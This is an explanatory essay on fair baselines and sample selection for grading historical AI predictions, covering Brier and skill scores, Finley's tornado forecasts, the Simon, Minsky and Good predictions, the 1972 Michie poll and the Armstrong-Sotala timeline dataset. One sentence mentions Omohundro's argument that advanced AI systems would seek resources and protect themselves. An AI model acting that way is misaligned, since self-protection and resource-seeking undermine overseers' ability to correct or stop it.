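# Choosing fair baselines for judging past predictions about AI

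## Why a verdict on past predictions needs a comparison

Scientists, entrepreneurs and critics have made predictions about artificial intelligence (AI) since the 1950s, and many of those predictions have now come due. A *prediction record* is a set of predictions by one person or group, together with their known outcomes. People mostly bring up such records to decide how far to trust today's forecasters. Calling a record good or bad requires a standard, usually called a *baseline*, which is a simple rule or a rival forecaster whose score on the same questions is used for comparison.

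Verdicts on the history of AI prediction differ widely. Mind Matters (2024), a news and commentary outlet, describes a "long and inglorious history of overpromising and underdelivering". Its first examples are predictions by two founders of the field. Herbert Simon said in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within 20 years, and Marvin Minsky said in 1970 that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. In *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh identifies disappointment as the main theme up to the early 2000s, but he adds that machine learning then beat expectations in one application after another.

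Some reviews of past predictions are favourable. For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Holden Karnofsky had researchers grade hundreds of old technology predictions by three science-fiction writers, and he concluded that their record seemed fine. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Dylan Matthews says he now thinks that the people who took powerful AI seriously in 2015 saw further than he did when he criticised them as a journalist. Both men wrote as staff of a foundation that funds work on AI risk, which is a reason to look closely at the standards they used. The blogger Dan Luu reviewed a Wikipedia list of well-known futurists and found that all of them had poor records.

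Part of the disagreement is about facts. Admirers of the inventor Ray Kurzweil credit him with 86% accuracy on a list of predictions that Luu scored at 7%, and no baseline can settle that. Much of the rest comes from using different standards. The Mind Matters article holds Simon and Minsky to the dates they gave. Matthews compares the AI worriers with himself and with mainstream computer scientists, banks and insurers, who in 2015 showed no sign of expecting a shock. Luu compares the futurists with people who knew their own industry deeply, such as Microsoft's early leaders, though he picked these people from memory and admits his choice may be biased. Karnofsky asks whether the writers did about as well as a thoughtful person might at something they tried casually, and concedes that he has no clear number separating "fine" from "bad". *Futurism's Track Record* compares futurists with the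 educated opinion of each period, and finds that they foresaw far better what would become technically possible but were often too optimistic about when. A forecaster can miss every date and still beat everyone else guessing at the time, so several of these verdicts could be true together.

### Hit rates, Brier scores and skill

The simplest score for a forecasting record is its *hit rate*, the share of predictions that came true. The State of AI Report, an annual review that ends with roughly ten predictions for the next twelve months, publishes its own, which few forecasters do. Of 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, its graders count 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, for a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partial hits. Readers can't judge the quality of the forecasting from that figure alone. Getting about half right would be remarkable if most of the 69 were long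 shots, but weak if most were things that any regular reader of the news expected.

A forecaster who attaches a probability to each prediction gives a grader more to work with. The usual score for such forecasts is the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens, because pᵢ and oᵢ differ by 0.5 and 0.5² = 0.25. If a forecaster says 80% for each of ten events and eight of them happen, the squared difference is 0.04 for each of those eight and 0.64 for each of the other two. These add up to 1.6, and dividing by ten gives a score of 0.16.

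Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who thinks an event is 70% likely and says so can expect a score of 0.21. Rounding up to 100% to sound decisive worsens the expected score to 0.30, which is worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%.

To bring in the baseline, divide one score by the other:

Skill score = 1 − (forecaster's score ÷ baseline's score)

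A skill score of 1 means a perfect forecast, 0 means no better than the baseline, and a negative score means worse. The forecaster who scored 0.16 has a skill of 1 − 0.16/0.25 = 0.36 against a coin flip. But if events of that kind had happened about 80% of the time in the past, a rule that repeats that frequency would also have given a forecast of 80%, and the forecaster's skill against that rule is zero.

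Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau introduced the Brier score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), where he worked through ten rain forecasts. His scale runs from 0 to 2 because he added the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so the scores here are halved to match the modern scale. The forecaster scored 0.095. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so always forecasting 30% would have scored 0.21, but nobody knew that frequency beforehand. If older climate records had suggested 20%, always forecasting that would have scored 0.22. The forecaster's skill is 0.62 compared with always forecasting 50%, 0.55 compared with 30%, and 0.57 compared with 20%. Ten forecasts are also very few. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a body of the World Meteorological Organization, cautions in its guide that skill scores are unstable in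 small samples, and that the rarer an event is, the easier it is to get a good Brier score without any skill.

### Finley's tornadoes

Rare events caused trouble long before Brier. In the spring of 1884 Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued tornado forecasts, usually twice a day, for 18 districts east of the Rocky Mountains. He then reported the share that had proved correct. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, sets out the pooled results:

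| | Tornado came | No tornado came | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 28 + 2,680 = 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6%. According to CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research centre, some districts reached 100% for all three months, as any district with no tornadoes and no warnings would.

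Within two months, the geologist G. K. Gilbert had found the "serious fallacy" in Finley's percentage. It treats forecasts of "tornado" and "no tornado" as equally hard, although tornadoes are very rare. Someone who never looked at a weather map and wrote "no tornado" all 2,803 times would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2% of the time.

How much skill Finley had depends on which forecasts his are compared with. A skill score needs a quantity that is better when lower, so we can use the number of wrong forecasts, which was 95 for Finley.

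| Baseline | Correct | Wrong | Finley's skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance: 100 warnings scattered at random | about 2,656 | about 147 | +0.36 |
| "No tornado" every time | 2,752 | 51 | −0.86 |

The chance baseline compares Finley with a rival who also issues 100 warnings but places them at random, and Finley did better than that rival. The constant baseline compares him with a rival who never issues a warning, and Finley made nearly twice as many mistakes. Both results are correct, but the second depends on counting a false alarm as exactly as bad as a missed tornado, which few people living in those districts would accept.

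Finley's forecasts did hold information. A tornado followed 28% of his warnings and 0.9% of his all-clears, against 1.8% of all occasions, so a tornado was about fifteen times as likely as usual after a warning. His warnings covered 28 of the 51 tornadoes. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, rebuilt the table for random forecasts with the same totals and found that they would catch about 2 tornadoes. The constant rule of never warning would catch none.

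Reading the forecasts as probabilities recovers this information. If each "tornado" becomes 28% and each "no tornado" becomes 0.9%, the Brier score is 0.0153, compared with 0.0179 for saying 1.8% on every occasion. Finley's skill is then about 0.14, so he beats the same base rate that had made him look bad. Both sets of percentages come from hindsight, so neither side gains an obvious advantage. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle reached the same 0.14 by another route in 1885. He later derived the +0.36 in the table but distrusted it, because he thought the real mistake was to average two unlike kinds of prediction into one percentage. Other scores that Murphy collects from the 1880s give Finley 0.22 and 0.52 on the same four numbers.

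In AI, the equivalent of forecasting "no tornado" is predicting that no machine will do all human work this year. Anyone could have made that prediction each January from 1965 to 1985, Simon's deadline, and been right every time without giving any indication of when a machine would.

### Five baselines and three conditions

Five baselines cover most of what a grader needs. Chance gives every possible answer equal odds, or assigns at random the same number of "yes" answers as the forecaster gave. A past-frequency baseline predicts an event as often as it happened in a *reference class*, a set of similar earlier cases. The *no-change rule* predicts that the present state or value will continue. The *trend rule* extends the recent rate of change of a measured quantity. A rival forecaster is another person, group or poll with predictions on the same questions from about the same time. Meteorologists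 seldom settle for chance, which the Joint Working Group says is usually not the best comparison. They prefer the long-term average or the no-change rule.

A baseline is fair only if it was available when the forecaster made the prediction, it answers the same question as the prediction, and the grader applies it equally to optimists and sceptics.

Whether a baseline may use information that forecasters didn't have was already disputed in the 1880s. The meteorologist H. H. Clayton objected that Gilbert's correction for chance used tornado frequencies from the months Finley was forecasting, when it should have used those of an earlier period. Neither Finley nor a rival forecaster could have known how many tornadoes the spring would bring. Murphy agrees with Clayton and notes that frequencies from the forecast period understate skill, because they give a forecaster no credit for seeing that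 the period would be unusual. The gap was small in Brier's example (0.21 against 0.22), but it can be much larger for AI. A line fitted through data up to 2026 is not a fair baseline for someone who wrote in 2005, because that person would have had to choose among several lines that all looked reasonable then.

Forecasts address the same question only if they share the same event, definition and deadline. Matthews's comparison has trouble meeting this standard because the insurers and computer scientists who seemed unworried in 2015 gave no probabilities, in his account. Their silence suggests a low expectation, but it is hard to score, so we can't measure how much better anyone else's forecasts were. Matthews may well be right that mainstream institutions were unprepared, but his argument supports a looser conclusion than a skill score would.

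Even treatment is the condition that partisans on either side are most likely to drop. If an optimist whose prediction arrives two years late gets credit for being "essentially correct", a sceptic who was two years out deserves the same. If a missed date counts as a plain miss for Simon, so does a "never" that lasted five years. Four years after grading the futurists, Luu tried to apply the same test to Ed Zitron, the most widely cited AI sceptic he knew of. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, he found Zitron wrong on roughly everything, with reasoning about as good as the average futurist's. These grades are one man's judgments, and Luu didn't run a simple rule on the same questions in either exercise, so the two records can be compared with each other but not yet with a baseline.

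### What Muehlhauser found when he looked for long-range records

All this assumes that a grader has forecasts clear enough to score. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for such forecasts to learn how accurate predictions over ten years or more tend to be, and how far his employer, the foundation Open Philanthropy, should rely on its own. He searched for systematic gradings of large collections of old forecasts and found a few, all with serious flaws. He then gathered old forecasting exercises to grade himself, but decided that the results would not justify the work. Finally, he commissioned a new study from a team whose earlier grading had been unusually transparent. The team treated every forecast as a claim that some event would first occur in about a certain year, which led to many odd judgments. His main finding, for which he gives seven reasons,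 was that we can learn little of value from such exercises.

Vague wording is the most familiar obstacle to grading forecasts. A 1980 forecast that world population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000 is easy to check. A 1964 forecast that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 is hard to check because it's unclear whether a chess program, or a machine that did well only on IQ tests, would count. Even exact forecasts can be impossible to grade when nobody kept the right statistics. The team commissioned to grade a 1967 forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000 found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted from age 15.

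Old forecasters also rarely said how sure they were, and Muehlhauser points out that a 50% hit rate should be judged differently for someone who claimed 90% confidence than for someone who claimed 50%. Most forecasters had little incentive to be accurate, since nobody had planned to check their predictions. Few studies had a design that could show why one method did better than another, and it is often unclear how far their results apply to other forecasts. The best evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments, but it is mostly about short-term forecasts. Most questions in his later project ran for one to six months, and few of the ten-year forecasts in his earlier one had come due when he published in 2005.

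A record of correct forecasts doesn't show skill without a baseline, because anyone can build a long one by choosing easy questions, such as whether world population will exceed five billion in ten years. Forecasters in fields with plenty of data, such as sport, may also earn better Brier scores than forecasters of rare disasters without being any better at forecasting. Tetlock avoided this problem by fixing the possible answers in advance. If a country's borders could stay the same, expand or contract, random guessing had a one-in-three chance of being right, and he could compare the experts with that. Old long-range forecasts seldom came with a list of alternatives, and Muehlhauser was not convinced by the random baselines that two of the studies constructed after the fact.

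He suggests two substitutes. One is to extend the earlier trend in a straight line, which a grader can still do decades later for anything that somebody measured at the time. The other is a simple poll of broadly educated people on the same statements, which is harder to apply later because it has to date from the time of the forecast. People asked today already know a good deal about how things turned out.

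## Which predictions belong in the record

A grader has to choose which predictions to count before applying a baseline, and that choice alone can determine the verdict. Mind Matters began its history of overpromising with Simon and Minsky because their predictions are famous, and they are famous largely because they failed. A list of famous failures can't be used to calculate a hit rate, because it omits everything else that people predicted. Boys Who Cried AI's *Marvin Minsky* is an entry in an anonymous online archive of failed AI predictions. Counting only the predictions in such an archive would give a hit rate of zero for any field, however good its forecasters were.

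Suppose experts in some field made 100 predictions, of which 70 came true and 30 failed. Later writers quote 15 of the failures, because they make good stories, and 5 of the successes. Anyone who knows the field only from those 20 quotations would think 75% of its predictions failed, when the true figure is 30%. The quotations show that well-informed people can be badly wrong, but not how often.

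Even a complete list of failures would mislead, because predictions with short deadlines fail first. AI Impacts, a research group that studies when powerful AI might arrive, explains this with an imaginary history in *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*. In a simplified version, three people make predictions in each of the years 1980, 1990 and 2000. One predicts human-level AI (a machine that can do roughly all the intellectual work a person can) in ten years, another in twenty, and the third in thirty. By the end of 2010 no such machine exists, and six of the nine predictions have failed: three ten-year predictions, two twenty-year ones and one thirty-year one. The ten-year predictions make up half of the failures but only a third of all the predictions. Someone who studied only the failures would think the forecasters expected human-level AI sooner than they did.

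### What Simon, Minsky and Good predicted

Muehlhauser (2016) read several histories of AI and tracked down the original texts of many early predictions to learn whether past hype was a reason to expect today's forecasts to be too optimistic. He concluded that the hype was real and peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people often exaggerate what some of the best-known predictions implied.

Simon's ten-year predictions match the original text. *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) is the printed version of a talk Simon gave on 14 November 1957 at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America. Simon and Allen Newell, who had worked together on some of the first AI programs, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion unless the rules barred it, would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and would write music that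 critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. They also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about such programs.

None of Simon and Newell's predictions had clearly come true by November 1967. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), a blog post with long extracts from the talk, gives 1997 as the year IBM's Deep Blue computer beat Garry Kasparov in a chess match, thirty years after the deadline. The theorem also came decades late. The music prediction is harder to grade, since Simon and Newell didn't specify which critics or how many. In the same talk they mentioned a computer at the University of Illinois that composed in the style of Palestrina, and a "competent judge" who found the result aesthetically interesting, so a lenient grader could almost have counted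 the prediction as met when Simon made it.

The talk's broadest prediction has no such deadline. Simon and Newell said that "in a visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. Muehlhauser thinks this sounds like they expected very general AI within a few decades, but he finds the meaning unclear. A grader who applied the ten-year deadline to it would attribute to them a forecast of human-level AI by 1967, which they never made.

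Simon's other famous prediction is that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Mind Matters dates it to 1965, which puts the deadline at 1985, while Muehlhauser dates it to 1960, which puts it at 1980. The prediction comes from a passage about which jobs people would still hold. Simon thought comparative advantage would decide this, meaning that work would go to whoever was relatively best at it. For example, if a machine does ten times as much bookkeeping in a day as a person and twice as much digging, a firm with few machines does best to use them for bookkeeping and leave people to dig. Simon expected people to keep their greatest advantage in rough physical work, some kinds of unprogrammed problem solving, and services that depend on meeting face to face.

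Muehlhauser takes this as a reason to doubt that Simon was talking about human-level AI. The passage doesn't soften the claim that much, because people could keep a comparative advantage even if machines could do everything, and Simon distinguished what machines could do "technologically" from what would happen "economically". Taken literally, the technical claim was wrong, since machines in 1980 could not do all human work. But quoting the famous sentence alone leaves out Simon's milder forecast that people would be only "somewhat less involved" in the day-to-day work of organisations.

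In 1961, Minsky said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within his lifetime and his listeners'. He died in 2016, but the prediction can't be graded because he said only that this "may" happen. In 1967 he made a firmer prediction, writing that he was convinced that "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" within a generation. If a generation is 20 to 30 years, the deadline fell between 1987 and 1997. This prediction failed, because machines in 1997 still could not do many things, including hold an ordinary conversation.

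The forecast of three to eight years that Mind Matters quotes is a different one, and Minsky denied having made it. Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, attributed it to him in Life magazine, with the detail that the machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Darrach added that other researchers found the timetable a little wishful, and that "give us 15 years" was a common remark. The evidence against the quotation, as Muehlhauser collects it, is strong:

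- Two historians of AI, Daniel Crevier and Pamela McCorduck, report that Minsky protested in writing, and Crevier has him denying the statement as soon as he saw it in print.
- Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot in the article, told McCorduck that many direct quotations were imaginary or out of context. He also said that his group never demonstrated anything for Darrach, whose article opens with an eyewitness account of a demonstration.
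- Darrach misspelled the robot's name, which was Shakey, and called the mathematician Alan Turing "Ronald". He wrote that the robot could explore the Moon for months without guidance, while Crevier says it could barely get along a straight corridor.

Minsky's denial of the 1970 quotation is also incompletely documented. When Muehlhauser wrote, he had not yet found a copy of Minsky's rebuttal. Minsky later recalled believing that an intelligent system would take "from four to four hundred years", but the earliest source Muehlhauser found for that statement dates from 1981. A careful grader would mark the 1970 quotation as disputed and assess the record without it. The Boys Who Cried AI entry lists it as Minsky's prediction for 1978 and doesn't mention the denial.

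I. J. Good, a British mathematician and cryptologist, poses a different problem, because he kept changing his date.

| Year | What Good predicted | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" | In 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½: about 1972 to 1989 |
| 1962 | A machine that could set off an explosive development in science | 1978 |
| 1965 | A machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity | "More probable than not" by the end of the century |
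| 1970 | The same kind of machine | About 1994, give or take ten years |

All four dates have passed, and Good was wrong each time about the event he described. A grader who enters every row records four misses for one underlying opinion, while one who enters only the last row records a single miss, by someone who had moved his date back over the years. Either choice is defensible if the grader makes it for everyone in advance. Good also hedged more than most. His 1959 dates applied only if such a brain appeared within a century, which he thought more likely than not. If "more probable than not" in 1965 meant 60%, his Brier score for that forecast is 0.36, a little worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast and far better than the 1 for a forecast made with certainty.

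### What the field expected in 1972

These men were leaders of a small field, and the rest of the field may not have shared their optimism. A 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists in or close to the subject offers a check. Donald Michie, of the Department of Machine Intelligence at Edinburgh, reported it in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973). One question was how many years it would take to build a computing system with intelligence at the adult human level. Sotala gives the counts for this question in *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, and they add up to 63 answers.

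| Answer | Number of experts | Share | Date implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0 | 0% | 1977 |
| 10 years | 1 | 2% | 1982 |
| 20 years | 16 | 25% | 1992 |
| 50 years | 20 | 32% | 2022 |
| More than 50 years | 26 | 41% | After 2022 |

Of the experts polled, 27% expected human-level machines within 20 years, 32% chose 50 years, and the remaining 41% (42% in Muehlhauser's version) expected them later. Sotala's comparison with a database of published forecasts suggests that experts who volunteer a date are more optimistic than experts who answer a poll, though he calls this a single data point.

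How "the field" scores depends heavily on which group a grader picks. For example, Simon's 1960 prediction, read literally, implies that human-level AI would exist by the end of 1992, as do Good's central dates from 1959 and 1962, so all three are wrong. Of the 63 experts in the poll, 46 were right on this question and 17 were wrong, a hit rate of 73%. That isn't evidence of great skill, since the no-change rule would have scored 100%, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the field as a whole expected thinking machines very soon.

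The figures also depend on when the predictions are graded. When Grace (2015) wrote about the poll in *Michie and overoptimism*, almost three quarters of its predictions had not yet come due. The fifty-year answers came due in 2022, so a strict grader can now add 20 more misses, although an error of a few years in a fifty-year forecast would be very different from Simon's. Grace points out that the median answer of fifty years was longer than in nearly all later surveys, where thirty to forty years was typical. She concludes that researchers may have been extremely optimistic at the very beginning but soon moved to something like modern views.

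AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that Michie's article gives little detail about the poll's method, and that it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself. Nobody seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were. There was apparently no option between 20 and 50 years, so some experts who chose 50 may have meant 35. This could explain part of the gap between the poll and later surveys, but not the 26 answers of more than 50 years.

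Timing may also explain some of the contrast between the poll and the famous predictions. Simon, Minsky and Good made most of theirs before the field's first serious disappointments. In 1966 a committee reported that machine translation of general scientific text was not in prospect, and the US government then cancelled its funding for such projects. The people polled in 1972 knew this. Some may also have had reasons to sound cautious. *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents*, a historical study of a June 1972 meeting of Michie and nine others, argues that the participants were disingenuous in claiming it was "too early" to speculate about the social effects of their work, and that threats to funding were part of the motive. This evidence concerns only ten people and a different question, but it is a reason not to treat the poll's answers as purely technical judgments.

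AI Impacts tried to measure how unusual the early public statements were. All six such predictions in its database from before 1980 gave a time shorter than thirty years, the median for the whole collection. If early forecasters had been no different from later ones, each would have had an even chance of falling below the median, and the chance of all six doing so would have been (1/2)⁶, or 1.6%. So the early statements probably were more optimistic than later ones. But the calculation treats the six as independent draws, which is doubtful when the forecasters knew each other's work, and it can't separate what early experts believed from what they chose to publish. The poll, with ten times as many people, suggests that the choice of what to publish matters a good deal.

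### Who gets into the collections

Most early publications on AI give no dates, and Muehlhauser suspects that sceptics had less reason to write about timing than optimists did. In a 1961 panel discussion, for example, John McCarthy, who founded the field with Marvin Minsky and others, told John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, that his picture of computing was almost completely false. Minsky offered to bet that a computer of the day, properly programmed, could read printed letters faster than a person. Pierce asked how long he would have to wait, and said he did not know what was going to happen. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, thought that pattern recognition and translation might need a new type of computer. Two years later he described machines that outsmart people as "a long way in the future". Pierce and Shannon had sounder expectations than Minsky and McCarthy,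 but neither gave a year, so a collection of dated forecasts would leave them out.

Collections of predictions also reflect their compilers' contacts. Muehlhauser sorted 65 individual forecasts of human-level AI from the best-known collection into groups. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. Together, these three sources supply about 70% of the total. Contractors for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gathered the forecasts. One of the futurists co-founded that institute, and most of Kruel's interviews appeared on a website it had created. Muehlhauser suspects that people with other contacts, for example in machine learning, might have found a different set. He found several forecasts in his own reading that the collection lacked.

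Muehlhauser thinks the AI boom of the 1980s was mostly about *expert systems*, programs that apply a specialist's rules to one narrow job, so graders should be careful about counting it as another failed promise of human-level AI. Investment in AI grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, then collapsed. One expert system configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Many people did expect too much of these products, and leading researchers warned of it during the boom, coining the phrase "AI winter" in 1984 to name the crash they feared. But the collection has only three individual forecasts of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992, by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the AI scientist David Waltz. All three relied on the growth of computing power and had little to do with expert systems. The evidence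 is mixed, as Muehlhauser says, but graders should identify specific forecasts of human-level AI before counting the 1980s against them.

### Five famous cases

A researcher can also study a few predictions closely instead of counting many. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, did this with five: the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that gave AI its name, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of the field, John Searle's Chinese Room argument, Ray Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009, and Steve Omohundro's argument that advanced AI systems would tend to seek resources and protect themselves. They restated each prediction in a form that could turn out false, identified its hidden assumptions, and asked how believable it should have seemed at the time.

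The paper's treatment of Dartmouth shows why that last step matters. The organisers, who included McCarthy, Minsky and Shannon, had as much expertise as anyone alive. They had long experience of reducing hard problems to simple models that worked, and they broke their plan into sensible parts, so an impartial observer in 1955 would have had good reason to trust them. Yet the paper judges their predictions to have been very wrong, because every task they listed proved much harder than they expected and none was complete in 2014. The judgment that no task is complete is now out of date, since machines use language fluently. The paper also reads the proposal strictly. The organisers promised only "a significant advance" on one or more problems if ten people worked on them for a summer, and they set no deadline for their broader claim that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of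 intelligence.

Searle's case depends even more on the graders. His thought experiment concerns whether a program that answers perfectly in Chinese understands Chinese, and he set no limit on what such a program could do. Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless drew three predictions from the intuitions behind it, marked two correct and found the third too early to judge. The hit rate on the two graded predictions is perfect, but Searle didn't write them, and other readers might have drawn different ones.

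The paper concludes from its five cases, among other things, that experts are generally overconfident and that models do better than expert judgment. Famous cases are weak evidence that experts in general are overconfident, because a confident expert who fails badly is more likely to become famous than a cautious one who turns out about right. A study group advising the US Air Force estimated around 1960 that machines would not do much military thinking on their own before 1980, and hardly anyone writes about it. Choosing famous cases also distorts the picture of outsiders. The paper includes Dreyfus because many of his criticisms proved right, but it leaves out Mortimer Taube, a librarian who published a book against AI four years before him. Muehlhauser found Taube's arguments so weak that he stopped reading after four chapters.

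One defence of using famous predictions is that overconfidence also appears where nobody selected for fame, such as in conference polls. That may be true, but the 1972 poll recorded no confidence levels, so it can't confirm it. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts who publish their predictions may differ from the mainstream, and cite Michie's figures. The case studies are more useful for showing how a forecast goes wrong. The Dartmouth organisers assumed they could soon write down formally what they understood informally, and anyone can check today's forecasts for the same assumption.

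### Choosing the sample first

Graders can avoid hand-picking predictions by fixing the source and the search method before looking at outcomes. A grader might take every dated statement in the proceedings of one conference, or every answer to one poll, and keep everything found. *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) is a natural source of this kind. The researchers listed hypothetical AI products and asked experts when each would reach the prototype and commercial stages. Because the list came before the answers, a later grader can count the products that arrived on time and those that didn't, without choosing which ones to mention. For future work, Muehlhauser suggests collecting every edition of every major AI textbook and comparing their contents over the years.

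The written rule has to cover the problems in the Simon, Minsky and Good cases. It should require the original text, since Muehlhauser often found that later accounts differed from it, and say how to treat a quotation the speaker denies. It should also specify whether a forecaster who changes his mind counts once or several times, and how many years "a generation" means. Undated statements should be counted in a separate category, so that people like Pierce stay in the total.

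Deadlines need the most care, because a rule that admits only predictions that have come due favours those with short deadlines. A better rule picks a date and records what each person in the sample implied about it, such as what each respondent to the Michie poll implied about 1992. An expert who answered "more than fifty years" can then be graded as right about 1992 without waiting for the fifty years to pass. Graders today usually know the famous outcomes already, so they can't choose a source in complete ignorance. But they can publish the rule before they begin searching, and have someone else apply it to the same source to check whether it selects the same predictions.

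## Many forecasts of one event: the dates given for human-level AI

The best-known collection of AI predictions is mostly about one event, the arrival of human-level AI. A common joke is that this event is always twenty years away. People usually tell the joke to argue that if researchers have been naming dates about two decades away since the 1950s, today's researchers are probably doing the same, and their dates tell us little.

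Much of the joke's authority comes from *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford and Kaj Sotala of the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They analysed an early version of the collection that Muehlhauser later found to draw heavily on three groups of people.

### How 95 statements became 95 dates

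Two contractors, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, searched the literature from 1950 onwards and found 257 predictions about AI, including philosophical arguments that machines can't think. Of these, 95 gave or implied a date for a machine with mental abilities comparable to a person's. Hardly anyone had given a probability and a year, such as "a 50% chance by 2040", so Armstrong reduced each statement to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year by which a forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the median answer in a survey. If a forecaster gave a date only for partial AI, or for AI far beyond human ability, he used that date unchanged.

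These rules are reasonable, but other reasonable rules give different dates. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned-up version of the collection, notes that "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" probably mean much the same thing, yet Armstrong's rules could put them 50 years apart. Muehlhauser found a 1977 article in which John McCarthy said AI would take "five to 500 years", which the midpoint rule would turn into a forecast for 2229.

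Forecasters also meant different things by "human-level AI." AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* compares two answers from Alexander Kruel's interviews. The AI researcher Pei Wang took the term to mean a machine that processes information on roughly the same principles as people do. Nils Nilsson, one of the field's early scientists, took it to mean machines that could do around 80% of human jobs. A questionnaire that asked only for dates would have hidden this difference.

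The 95 dates disagreed widely, and gaps of fifty years between experts were common. But many predictions put AI 16 to 25 years after the forecaster wrote, including 21 (34%) of the 62 that Armstrong and Sotala labelled expert and 13 (39%) of the 33 they labelled non-expert. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and a chart of them looked much like the charts for experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions added nothing to amateur guesses, and that recent predictions might well suffer from the same errors as the failed ones.

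Armstrong and Sotala had theoretical reasons to expect experts to do poorly at dating human-level AI. Research on expert judgment finds that experts do best on repeated tasks where they soon learn whether they were right. Someone who predicts when human-level AI will arrive makes one forecast about a machine that has never existed and will probably get no feedback for decades. Armstrong and Sotala also pointed out that people are fairly good at estimating how long a known amount of work will take, but much worse at estimating when someone will have a new idea. Many forecasters assumed without argument that AI needed only more work or faster computers.

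### The expert column

The comparison between experts and non-experts was based on a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column recording who was an expert. Eight columns recorded how each forecaster arrived at a date, and one was "expert authority". That label applied to 62 of the 95 predictions, the same as the number of supposed experts, and Sotala agreed that this must have been the source of the mistake.

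The "expert" label apparently covered experts who relied on their own intuition and non-experts who relied on what experts had told them. An AI researcher who argued from a model therefore counted as a non-expert, and a journalist who repeated a researcher's opinion counted as an expert. Rodney Brooks, Ray Kurzweil, Jürgen Schmidhuber, I. J. Good and Hans Moravec each appeared in both groups. Brad Darrach, who published the forecast that Minsky denied making, was among the experts, and the AI researcher Marcus Hutter was among the non-experts. The data also included Armstrong's own 2007 forecast of AI in 2207. He says in *AI timeline prediction data* that he counted it as a non-expert prediction and no longer stands by it.

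Grace thought the labels still had some value, since only about ten of the 95 looked obviously wrong to her. But the similarity between 34% and 39% mostly shows that people who give reasons for their dates choose similar dates to people who don't, which is a much less interesting finding. The correction spread slowly. AI Impacts described the finding as in doubt in June 2015, almost a year before Grace published the details, and Muehlhauser removed it from his review of AI forecasts in July 2016.

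Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by field and counted again, using a wider band of 10 to 25 years. He used "AGI researchers" for people working specifically on artificial general intelligence, meaning machines with broad human-like ability.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
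| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ a good deal. Among people outside these fields, only 13% chose the band that supposedly attracts everyone, and half put AI more than 75 years away. The samples are small, though. AI Impacts counts just 13 AGI researchers in its version of the data, so 54% is about seven people. For forecasts made since 2000, the same page gives a median date of 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers, so the choice of experts can shift the date by 18 years.

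### Public statements and surveys

AI Impacts also removed duplicates, survey averages entered as individual forecasts, repeated forecasts by the same person within ten years, and some statements that weren't about general AI. It added a few missing forecasts and ended with 65. The median of Armstrong's dates was 2030 both before and after the cleaning.

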